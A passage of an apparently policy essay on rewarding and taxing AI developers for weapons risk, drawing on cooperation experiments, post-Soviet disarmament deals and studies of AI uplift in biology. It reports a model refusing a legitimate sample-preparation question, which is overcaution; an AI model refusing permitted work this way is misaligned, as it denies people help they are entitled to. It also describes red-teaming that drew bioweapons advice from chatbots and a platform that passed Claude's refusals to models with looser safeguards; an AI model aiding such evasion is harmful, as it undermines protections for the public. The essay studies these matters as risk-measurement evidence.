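Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried giving people better information partway through. They again used groups of six and ten rounds, with 240 people at an Australian university. With a known target of $120, 90% of groups collected enough. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% collected $120. Some groups learned after five rounds that the target was between $108 and $132, and 70% of those collected $120. With only ten groups of each kind, this improvement could be due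 to chance, although the warned groups did pay in reliably more after the warning. Even then, only two of the ten collected the $132 that was certain to be enough, which would have cost each person $22.

Nobody knows how capable or widespread an AI model must be before a major attack becomes likely, and there may be no sharp threshold. Warnings about catastrophe are therefore unlikely to make governments cooperate unless something else changes what they gain or lose by cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade limits on countries that stay out of an agreement, or technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them. A safety test might work like such a standard if passing it once let a company sell its model in every country that recognised the result.

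### Do people respond better to rewards or penalties?

In 2011 the psychologists Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined the results of many cooperation experiments and found that rewards and penalties both increased cooperation, with no reliable difference between them. For a global scheme, who has to provide the incentive and whether they will may matter more than whether it is a reward or a penalty.

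People who agree on rules don't always agree on penalties for breaking them. *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024) describes an experiment in which groups managed a shared resource and could set their own rules. Nearly all agreed on how to conserve it, but only about a third agreed on penalties for breaking the agreement. Groups with penalties earned a median of about 398 tokens, compared with 358 for the others. Groups that coordinated their penalties did best in the final round of discussion. Since the groups chose whether to have penalties, those that had them may have been better at cooperating anyway.

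The best choice may also change over time. In the computer model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy was to use rewards while few players cooperated and switch to penalties once enough did. This keeps costs down because few players qualify for rewards at first and few deserve penalties later. But the researchers doubted that governments could follow this policy, because penalties are hard to include in international agreements.

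The kind of penalty also matters. Irwin's paper for the World Bank, *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, recommends letting those who cooperate punish those who don't without withdrawing their own cooperation. But the only way Barrett's treaty members can punish a country that leaves is to do less themselves, which for AI would mean weakening their own safety laws.

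### Are governments like students?

We can probably learn little about governments from the exact success rates in these experiments. A student decides alone, within an hour or so, about a few euros, while a government has to satisfy voters, companies and its own ministries, and may leave office before the benefits arrive. The comparisons between versions of a game are more useful, because the same kinds of people behaved very differently when only the rules changed. Barrett and Dannenberg also saw a resemblance to real climate talks, in which countries agreed on a limit to warming and then pledged too little to meet it.

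Most of these games gave every player the same amount of money, but states differ greatly in wealth. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that first made three poor players pay the maximum and three rich players pay nothing. When the players could later choose, the rich ones still paid much less. Groups did far better if players could make pledges, because the rich could then signal that they would make up the difference. Developing countries may want a similar signal before they accept AI rules written by richer countries.

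Hurlstone's laboratory game also differed from agreements between governments in two ways. After every round, a computer showed everyone exactly what each player had paid, but a government can pass a safety law and quietly fail to enforce it, and other governments may not find out for years. Every student lost money in a disaster, whereas some governments want the weapons that the scheme is supposed to prevent.

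## How well have rewards worked in weapons security before?

Governments have paid other governments to disarm before, most of all after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The collapse left about 30,000 nuclear weapons, an estimated 40,000 tons of chemical weapons and thousands of scientists who knew how to make more, spread across 15 new countries that struggled to pay their staff. The United States had so much to lose from a theft that it was willing to pay without waiting for others.

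### Destroying Soviet weapons

In November 1991 the US Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme became known as Nunn-Lugar or Cooperative Threat Reduction. The United States supplied equipment, money and expertise, and in return Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan let Americans help them move, store and dismantle weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, Congress had authorised nearly $9 billion for the Pentagon's programme by 2012, and had provided more than $13 billion counting related work by other departments.

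The results are unusually easy to measure. DTRA, the Pentagon agency that runs the programme, counts 2,531 missiles destroyed, up to 7,616 warheads deactivated and 24 nuclear storage sites with better security. These totals include every missile and warhead left in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

American money was only partly responsible for this. Russia had to cut its arsenal anyway under START, a 1991 arms treaty, and the other three countries had promised in 1992 to send their warheads to Russia. The programme probably made the work faster and safer. Ukraine also wanted more than money, and it received reactor fuel for its warheads and a 1994 promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Any state that receives a similar offer today will remember that Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014.

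The Americans often had trouble seeing what they were paying for. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometres of fencing for Russian warhead stores, but Russia's defence ministry insisted on installing it itself and reportedly made little progress. More advanced equipment sat unused because the ministry would not let Americans inside the stores. The two governments did not agree on limited access until 2003.

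The programme also lasted only as long as Russia wanted it. DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists 7,616 deactivated warheads, 82% of the 2018 target of 9,265. Russia let the original agreement lapse in June 2013, and the agency's later summary gives the same figure.

Some members of Congress had objected from the start that the aid would free Russian money for new weapons. That was hard to prove in the 1990s, when Russia had little money for new weapons or for securing old ones, and might have left the old ones in poorly guarded stores without the aid. The objection became stronger as Russia grew richer. When Russia planned to spend $700 billion on modernising its forces by 2020, it could clearly afford to guard its old weapons itself.

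### Paying the scientists

The United States, the European Union and others also paid for science centres in Moscow and Kyiv. The centres gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research so that they would be less likely to sell their skills to Iran, North Korea or terrorists. The Moscow Times reported that the Moscow centre, which opened in 1994, had received $1 billion. The Kyiv centre has spent more than $470 million on nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026).

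Nobody can count the sales of secrets that rewards prevented, so the best evidence comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, described in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2005). About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran or Syria. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no such difference. This suggests that contact with Western colleagues may have mattered as well as the money. But the scientists who applied for Western grants may already have been friendlier to the West, and those who said they would consider such a job might not have taken it.

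A separate programme at the US Energy Department had trouble finding the right people to pay. It claimed to have worked with more than 16,770 scientists. The GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, examined projects involving about 6,450 of them and found that more than half claimed no weapons experience. Because the programme reported how many scientists it paid, its managers had an incentive to find more scientists, whether or not they were dangerous. After the GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) recommended stricter checks, the department's intelligence office began reviewing participants' backgrounds, and the programme decided to phase out more than 50 projects at lower-priority institutes.

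The grants also helped the institutes that had built the weapons. Most of the scientists kept their old jobs, and a 1995 audit quoted by the National Academies warned that they might still spend part of their time on weapons. Laboratory officials later told auditors that Western money had helped them recruit and keep important staff. In 2008 Congress discovered that some of the institutes receiving American aid were also working on Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought supporting the institutes had probably undone whatever good the Moscow centre did.

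Both centres eventually lost a government they depended on. Russia decided to leave the Moscow centre once its economy had recovered, and its ambassador in Washington called the centre "a little bit outdated". Schweitzer (2012) adds that sceptics saw too few commercial results and thought Russian scientists had other sources of money by then. The Kyiv centre lost the United States, one of its funders. American representatives attended a board meeting in September 2025 that approved new research funding. Four months later, the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) ordered withdrawal from the centre and 65 other bodies. The European Union still funds the centre, but the war has given Ukrainian scientists new reasons to look for work elsewhere.

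### Turning warheads into electricity

In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Weapons designers want uranium in which about 90% of the atoms split easily, while a power plant needs only 4–5%. Russia therefore diluted the weapons uranium and shipped it to the United States as reactor fuel. By 2000 it was turning 30 tonnes of weapons uranium into 900 tonnes of fuel a year.

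Russia delivered the last of the fuel made from its warhead uranium in 2013. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013) reports that the fuel had supplied nearly 10% of American electricity for 15 years. Pavlov and Rybachenkov's *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal* estimates that Russia earned as much as $17 billion, or about $850,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) describes an $8 billion programme. The figures probably differ because, after 1999, the American company paid only for the enrichment work and Russia sold the natural uranium separately.

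Pavlov and Rybachenkov had worked for the Russian government, and Rybachenkov had defended the deal in parliament, so they had reason to judge it favorably. But the facts support their judgment, because each side got something it wanted besides disarmament. American power companies needed fuel, and Russia's nuclear industry badly needed customers. In 1999 the sale provided almost 3% of the Russian federal government's revenue.

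It was also easy to check. American monitors measured the flow and enrichment of uranium in three pipes at each plant, two carrying the ingredients and one carrying the finished fuel. Later they installed instruments that did this remotely. The monitors did not need to see a warhead, and Russia kept the exact composition of its weapons uranium secret by diluting it at home.

Even so, the deal nearly collapsed. In 1996 Congress privatised the American buyer and limited sales of the natural uranium in the fuel, which left the company unable to pay for part of each delivery. Shipments stopped for more than six months before the governments agreed in 1999 that Russia could take back an equivalent amount of natural uranium. That year, nationalists in the Russian parliament tried to end the deal, which critics called "daylight robbery". They failed, but Russia refused to extend the deal beyond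 2013 because it wanted the rest of its surplus uranium for its own power industry.

### Sharing the bill

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States wanted other rich countries to pay more for weapons security. In 2002 the Group of Eight (G8), which then included Russia, set up the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. Its members aimed to spend $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. Much of the early money went to destroying chemical weapons and scrapping old nuclear submarines. By 2010 Russia and its partners had dismantled 112 of the 120 retired submarines in north-west Russia, according to a document published by the G7 Research Group. Russia paid a significant share of the costs, which made it less likely that it was taking part just for the money.

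The partnership now has 31 members, not including Russia, and works mainly by matching donors with projects. Davenport (2026) reports in *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership* that the partnership carried out 344 projects in 158 countries in 2025. Nearly half were on nuclear and radiological security, more than 100 on biological threats and 56 on chemical threats.

Members choose what to fund, so each can support projects that matter to its own security. This makes joining easier but does little to stop free-riding. The results have also become harder to measure. It is easy to confirm that a submarine has been dismantled, but harder to tell what was achieved by training a customs officer who may never meet a smuggler. The Global Partnership (2026) commissioned its first independent evaluation only in 2025, after more than two decades, and concedes that its precise impact has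 been difficult to quantify.

The partnership has begun to consider AI. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025), the report of a workshop held with the Canadian government, found that governments had done little to turn concern about new technologies into programmes. It suggested that the partnership publish specific problems for companies to solve, as NATO does in its programme for start-ups. Governments could use such a list to award prizes for defensive software.

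### Nuclear technology as a reward

All these programmes dealt with weapons or knowledge that already existed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a reward for never building weapons. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and requires members to help others use it if they can. The IAEA supplies equipment and training for uses such as cancer treatment, farming and electricity generation.

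Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But most members never wanted a bomb, and many joined mainly because they wanted their neighbours to promise not to build one either. It is therefore hard to know how much the treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology discouraged countries from building weapons.

The reward can also help a country build the weapon. India, which has never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes. Safeguards reduce this danger, but engineers keep what they have learned. An AI scheme that rewarded responsible countries with advanced chips would have the same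 problem, because a country could later use the chips to train a dangerous model.

Many members also complain that the five recognised nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain by disarming. The treaty's 2026 Review Conference, which Pan and Cheng hoped would promote incentive schemes for AI, failed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* notes that Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but several countries were prepared to hinder it in 2026.

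### Buying time in North Korea

North Korea received a much more specific offer. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it promised the United States that it would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium plants. In return it would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for weapons. An international consortium planned to finish the first reactor by about 2003. The two reactors would cost roughly $4.6 billion, and South Korea would pay most of it.

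IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen plants, and the freeze held for eight years. Without it, the plants could have made enough plutonium for dozens of weapons in that time. But oil shipments often arrived late, partly because members of Congress disliked paying for them, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

That October the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another way to make weapons material. The consortium stopped delivering oil, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Supporters of the agreement point to the plutonium that North Korea did not make while the freeze lasted. Critics reply that it took the oil while preparing another route to a bomb. Both are right, and the case shows why a scheme that rewards stopping one dangerous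 activity needs some way to detect substitutes. An AI developer that accepted money to withhold a chatbot could similarly put the same knowledge into a specialised biological tool.

### A promise that nobody defined

The Biological Weapons Convention contains a promise similar to one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article X, members must help each other use biology for peaceful purposes through the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. They must also avoid applying the convention in ways that hamper each other's economic development. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) explains that negotiators based much of the wording on the nuclear treaty, and that the promise gave countries with no interest in biological weapons another reason to join.

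Article X does not set a required amount of aid, so each government decides for itself whether it has done enough. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that American sanctions violate the article by keeping medical and biological supplies from them. Western governments reply that they provide plenty of help and do not block legitimate trade. No institution can settle the argument. Members have had a formal system for reporting their cooperation since 2011, but only 12 states, the European Union and the Global Partnership had used it by the time of the study.

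Aid can also create suspicion. In 2022 Russia alleged that American-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were breaking the convention. Ukraine and the United States rejected this and pointed out that the work had been public for years. Russia made a similar accusation against the Kyiv science centre. Since the convention has no inspectors, a donor cannot easily disprove such claims, and other governments may become more cautious about helping.

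Members nearly agreed on a clearer system in December 2024. Canada and the Philippines had proposed a 20-member steering group to manage cooperation, with a voluntary fund to pay for it. The chair's plan to finalise the details appeared to have broad support but did not reach consensus. The working group's proposals are due to go to a review conference in 2027. Even if members accept the proposal, rich states will decide how much to give, and nobody will verify that the recipients have no weapons programme.

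### Trading viruses for vaccines

A newer bargain would reward countries for sharing dangerous pathogens quickly with scientists. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), objecting that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Scientists need such samples to develop tests and vaccines, but the country that reports an outbreak may face travel and trade restrictions and then be among the last to get the vaccine.

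The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, is meant to solve this through a system of pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), which is critical of the treaty, quotes the main terms. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. Legally binding contracts would make the reward far more definite than anything in Article X.

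The system does not exist yet. Governments left the details to an annex due in May 2026 and missed the deadline. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens to cover and what role laboratories and genetic databases should have. Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, though WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says governments still intend to finish it by May 2027. They have planned three more rounds of talks from January to March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted. The United States, home to many large drug companies, left the WHO in January 2026.

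This case resembles AI more than the uranium sale does because much of the value lies in information. Once a laboratory publishes a virus's genetic sequence, companies can copy it and may no longer need the sample. A country that shared the sequence first would have little left to bargain with if the vaccines didn't arrive. Before the next outbreak, the negotiators therefore have to agree on the reward and on who can use the databases.

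### Why some deals lasted

The more successful bargains paid for things that both sides could count, and the recipient wanted the payment enough to allow some checking.

| Bargain | What the parties could count | Why the recipient agreed | How the payer could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Shortage of money and a duty to disarm | Visits, with limits at warhead stores | Large reductions until Russia ended the original programme |
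| Science centres | Grants and scientists | Unpaid salaries | Project records and audits | Some evidence of benefit, but poor targeting in a related programme |
| Uranium purchase | Tonnes of uranium | Income and work for its plants | Measurements in pipes | Russia delivered all 500 tonnes |
| Agreed Framework | Known plutonium plants | Oil, reactors and better relations | IAEA inspectors at those plants | An eight-year freeze, then collapse |
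| Article X | No agreed measure | Access to biology and trade | No inspectorate | A continuing dispute |

A rich payer helped too, but it also had to keep paying when its own politics changed. American politics disrupted the uranium sale, the oil deliveries to North Korea and the Kyiv centre. The uranium sale held up best, probably because American power plants wanted the fuel whether or not politicians cared about disarmament.

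None of the successful deals needed every country to take part. The United States could pay for much of the Soviet clean-up alone because most of the danger was in four countries. Governments trying to make every AI developer in the world more careful have a much harder task.

### Do rewards teach states to be dangerous?

North Korea received an offer of two reactors because it had alarmed its neighbours, while poor countries that had never tried to make plutonium received no similar offer. If governments reward countries that threaten them, others may decide to look threatening, and those already rewarded may demand more.

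This objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on how the payer sets the price. Russia received roughly what reactor fuel was worth. Since enriching uranium to weapons grade and then diluting it costs more than making reactor fuel directly, nobody could have profited by producing new weapons-grade uranium for sale. The deal also covered a fixed quantity of uranium from weapons that the Soviet Union had built for other reasons. What North Korea received depended much more on how worried other governments were, which gave North Korea an incentive to keep them worried.

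Few states would also start a weapons programme just to be paid to give it up, because a programme is expensive and can bring sanctions or even an attack. When the danger already exists, refusing to pay can leave it in place. The United States could have left Russia's warheads behind broken fences to discourage future extortion, but Americans would have borne part of the risk.

Payers can reduce the temptation further by setting a cut-off date, paying in stages after each verified step and asking the recipient to share the cost. They could also reward countries that were never dangerous, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but much of the money would then go to countries that would have behaved well anyway. None of these measures solves the problem completely, because rewards change behaviour most when they go to the countries that behave worst.

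The same problem could arise with AI companies. Under the invented tax of €1 million for each point of risk, a company that builds a model with a score of 40 and reduces the score to 25 owes €25 million. A company whose model scored 25 from the start owes the same, so the first company gains nothing by starting with a dangerous model. But if a government instead paid €1 million for each point removed, the first company would receive €15 million and the second nothing. Companies might then build dangerous models to be paid for fixing them. Any reward for safety should therefore be based on how a product compares with a common standard, not with an earlier version that the company chose.

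### Can anyone buy back an AI model?

A government that pays a company €100 million to delete a dangerous model can watch an engineer erase the file, but it cannot be sure that nobody has kept a copy. Another company may also train a similar model a year later for less money. By contrast, when Russia diluted a tonne of weapons uranium, there was one tonne less in the world, and anyone who wanted to replace it needed large enrichment plants. The dilution also produced fuel for the buyer, which deleting a model would not.

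Paying a company to keep its weights private would be easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether it has published them, but a leak or theft would be harder to detect. The government would also have to pay again for each new model, and every other company with a similar model could ask for the same payment. The price might rise whenever someone made a more alarming model.

AI companies are also less likely to need money than Russia's laboratories were in the 1990s. A modest grant mattered a lot to a scientist who had not been paid for months, but it would hardly change the plans of a company that can afford to train a leading model. Access to a large market might matter more to the company, which is why supporters of a global scheme also consider trade incentives.

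Rewards of the older kind could still pay for much of the defence against AI-assisted attacks. Even with good instructions, an attacker needs materials and equipment, and many of these are easier to count than software. A rich country could pay a poorer one to guard its radioactive sources or secure its collections of dangerous pathogens, and send inspectors to check that it had done so. It could also fund jobs for biologists with sensitive skills, if it could identify the right people. AI chips can be counted too, but governments and companies want them far more than Russia wanted its surplus uranium in 1993, so they would demand a higher price to give them up.

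## Can a model's contribution to weapons risk be measured?

Inspectors could weigh Russia's surplus uranium, so both governments knew what each payment had bought. The tax that Pan and Cheng propose needs a similar measure for an AI model, which rises when the model makes an attack more likely and falls when its developer makes it safer.

### Exams and mock attackers

The cheapest test is to give the model an exam. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored 55–61%. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts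 on questions in their own specialities. These scores show that a model has the knowledge, but not whether a person with little training could get it out of the model and use it.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to AI models and tested them on computer-based biology problems. These novices were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of four tests. *Novice Uplift?*, a post on the blog thinkingaides, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with models still got most answers wrong. They also did not make full use of the models, scoring 28% on the virology test, about half of what the latest models scored by themselves.

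Developers also hire experts to act as attackers, a practice called red-teaming. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that several chatbots gave such experts detailed and alarming advice. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one answered questions he had not thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Red-teaming is good at finding holes in a model's safeguards but is a poor measure of uplift, because an expert can tell good advice from bad and a novice often can't, and because nobody attempts the same task without the model for comparison.

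### A trial in a real laboratory

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from trials that compare people with and without a model. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

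The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the models ran without their usual safety filters. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In growing cells, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

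The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that there was probably no large effect. A real attacker might do better or worse than the participants. An attacker would have to find or build the fully equipped laboratory that the trial provided, but could study between sessions and ask others for help, which participants could not do.

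*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, found that many novices failed because they lacked a workable plan, not just practical skill. In one task, 12 of the 77 people with models succeeded. The original study counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, which suggested that most of them then failed at the bench. But many had asked for several materials at once, and the notebooks showed that some of these people went on to use the wrong ones or chose the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among those who reached the bench with a workable plan was 41%, compared with 21% under the original count.

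These 29 people may have been the most able, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. But many of the others appear to have failed partly because the models gave them bad advice, which developers can fix more easily than they can teach manual skill through a screen. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Only another trial could show how many more novices would succeed with the newer models.

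The delay in getting results is a problem for a tax in any case. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and Active Site published the results six months after the trial ended. By December 2026 those models were more than a year old, and their developers had replaced them several times. A government that waited for this kind of evidence would tax models that few people still used.

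### What the newest tests have found

Other evidence is more recent but less direct. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2025 that these models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. Hong and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say there is little research into whether high test scores lead to better laboratory work.

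Developers publish their own results in documents called system cards. Anthropic sorts its models into two tiers of chemical and biological ability. Roughly, CB-1 means that a model can help people make known weapons, and CB-2 means that it can help them make new ones. In mid-2026 Anthropic put its Mythos 5 model in CB-1 but called the decision not to put it in CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It put the next version, Mythos 5.1, in CB-1 too.

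Mythos 5.2 followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model to write reports on stand-in problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the plans probably wouldn't have worked.

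Developers can also learn from actual misuse. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Anthropic's filters had kept the researcher away from its strongest models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift. Cases like this involve people with real aims, but nobody can rerun them without the model to see what difference it made. Anthropic also could not always tell weapons research from legitimate medicine, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*.

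### Is the danger exaggerated?

In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) think the United States gives too much attention to imagined weapons and too little to real ones. Russia has used chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, yet AI-enabled biological weapons get more press coverage. They say people from other fields have dominated the debate since the attacks of September 2001 with scenarios that nobody tested, while the government closed the committees and conferences where technical experts advised officials. Arnold and Mauroni expect the country to be unprepared when an attack comes.

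Their case is mainly about priorities, so it could be right even if AI does give attackers substantial help. The history of terrorism gives a more direct reason for doubt. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, because most people do not want to commit one and those who do seldom have the expertise or resources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees the same fact as a reason for concern, because if a lack of skill has held such people back, a machine that supplies the skill could be very dangerous.

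The two sides also disagree about what kind of skill an attacker needs. Sceptics see "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, as a barrier that no chatbot can remove. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish manual techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement to solve a problem that nobody has described before, which takes years to develop. They argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only the basic skills. Active Site's trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

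Evidence since the trial supports those who are worried, because the models have improved and some of the errors that held novices back have gone. That evidence is much less informative about how many people would attempt an attack, which testing a model cannot show. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine testable predictions about such an attack, which makes the dispute easier to settle.

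### From a score to a price

Suppose governments nevertheless agreed on a way to score models. To turn a score into a corrective tax, they would have to estimate how much a model with that score raises the yearly probability of an attack, and then multiply the increase by the damage an attack would do. For a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the results look like this:

| Increase in yearly probability | Expected damage per year |
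|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million |

A large AI company might hardly notice a $1 million bill, while a $100 million bill could change its plans. We can't learn from experience which row is right, because even at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, a century would probably pass without a disaster.

The laboratory trial doesn't narrow the range much. If the yearly probability of a $1 trillion attack were 1 in 10,000 without AI, the expected damage would be $100 million a year. A model that made success 1.42 times as likely would add $42 million to that. But the trial's plausible range for this multiplier is 0.74 to 2.62, so the change could be anywhere from a $26 million reduction to a $162 million increase. On that evidence alone, a government would not know whether to charge the company or pay it. If the probability without AI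 were instead 1 in a million, each of these damage estimates would be 100 times smaller.

An attack also takes several steps. If a model made each of five steps 1.42 times as likely to succeed and the gains multiplied, the whole attack would be almost six times as likely to succeed and the bill would rise to about $480 million. The gains did not multiply in the trial, where the estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32. The calculation also assumes that the number of attackers stays the same, although easy access to advice might tempt more people to try.

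The damage is just as uncertain. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. COVID-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, a loss of $13 trillion at that value. An engineered disease might kill fewer people or many more.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what people should be willing to pay for safety. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Because the risk is spread over one or two decades, the payment is too. There is precedent for large sacrifices in response to small risks. During the pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

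Jones then allows for the possibility that spending achieves little. In his simplest formula, the ratio of safety spending to other consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life. He assumes that spending 1% more would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. The risk is 1%, and the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so safety spending should be about 1.8% of other consumption. In his fuller simulations, spending at least 1% of national output every year is worthwhile in most cases, and the average is above 8%. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending doesn't work.

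Jones makes a strong argument for spending much more on safety than governments do now, but it gives little help with a tax bill. He studies the risk that AI causes human extinction, whether through attackers or through a system nobody can control. He assumes a risk of between 0% and 2%, because nobody has measured it. The estimate could guide a country's total budget for AI safety, but it doesn't divide the cost among companies or show how much one chatbot adds to the risk.

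### When a similar model already exists

The danger an AI model adds, called its marginal risk, depends on what else an attacker could use, so it can be much smaller than the model's abilities suggest. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whoever emits it.

Suppose one open-weight model raises the yearly probability of the $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000, and a rival then releases an equally capable one. Most people who would misuse the second model already have the first, so the second might add only 1 in a million. A tax on marginal risk would charge the first company $100 million a year and the second $1 million, although their models are equally dangerous. The first company could then ask for a reassessment. If its model disappeared, attackers would switch to the rival's, so its model now also adds only about $1 million a year in expected damage. Both assessments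 would be correct, but together the companies would pay $2 million a year for $101 million of expected damage.

Splitting the $101 million equally would recover the full cost, but it would not give either company much power to reduce the danger, since better safeguards on one model would send attackers to the other. Something like this already happens. In one case that Business Standard describes, a platform gave people hidden access to Claude and, when Claude refused a request, automatically passed it to other models with looser safeguards.

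*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) gives a small example of how close those substitutes can be. A molecular biologist asked several models a legitimate question about preparing medical samples and graded the answers. Two open-weight Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85% at their best settings, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on safety grounds. One question and one grader can't establish which model is better, but if the pattern holds for dangerous questions, Anthropic's refusal provided very little protection and a tax on Opus 5.5 would have done little to improve safety.

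Companies could abuse this reasoning, because each can say its model is only slightly more capable than the last one on the market. After ten such releases, the danger may have grown a great deal without any company owing much. An assessor could avoid this by comparing every model with the technology of a fixed year, such as 2024, but a company would then pay for dangers that would exist without its model.

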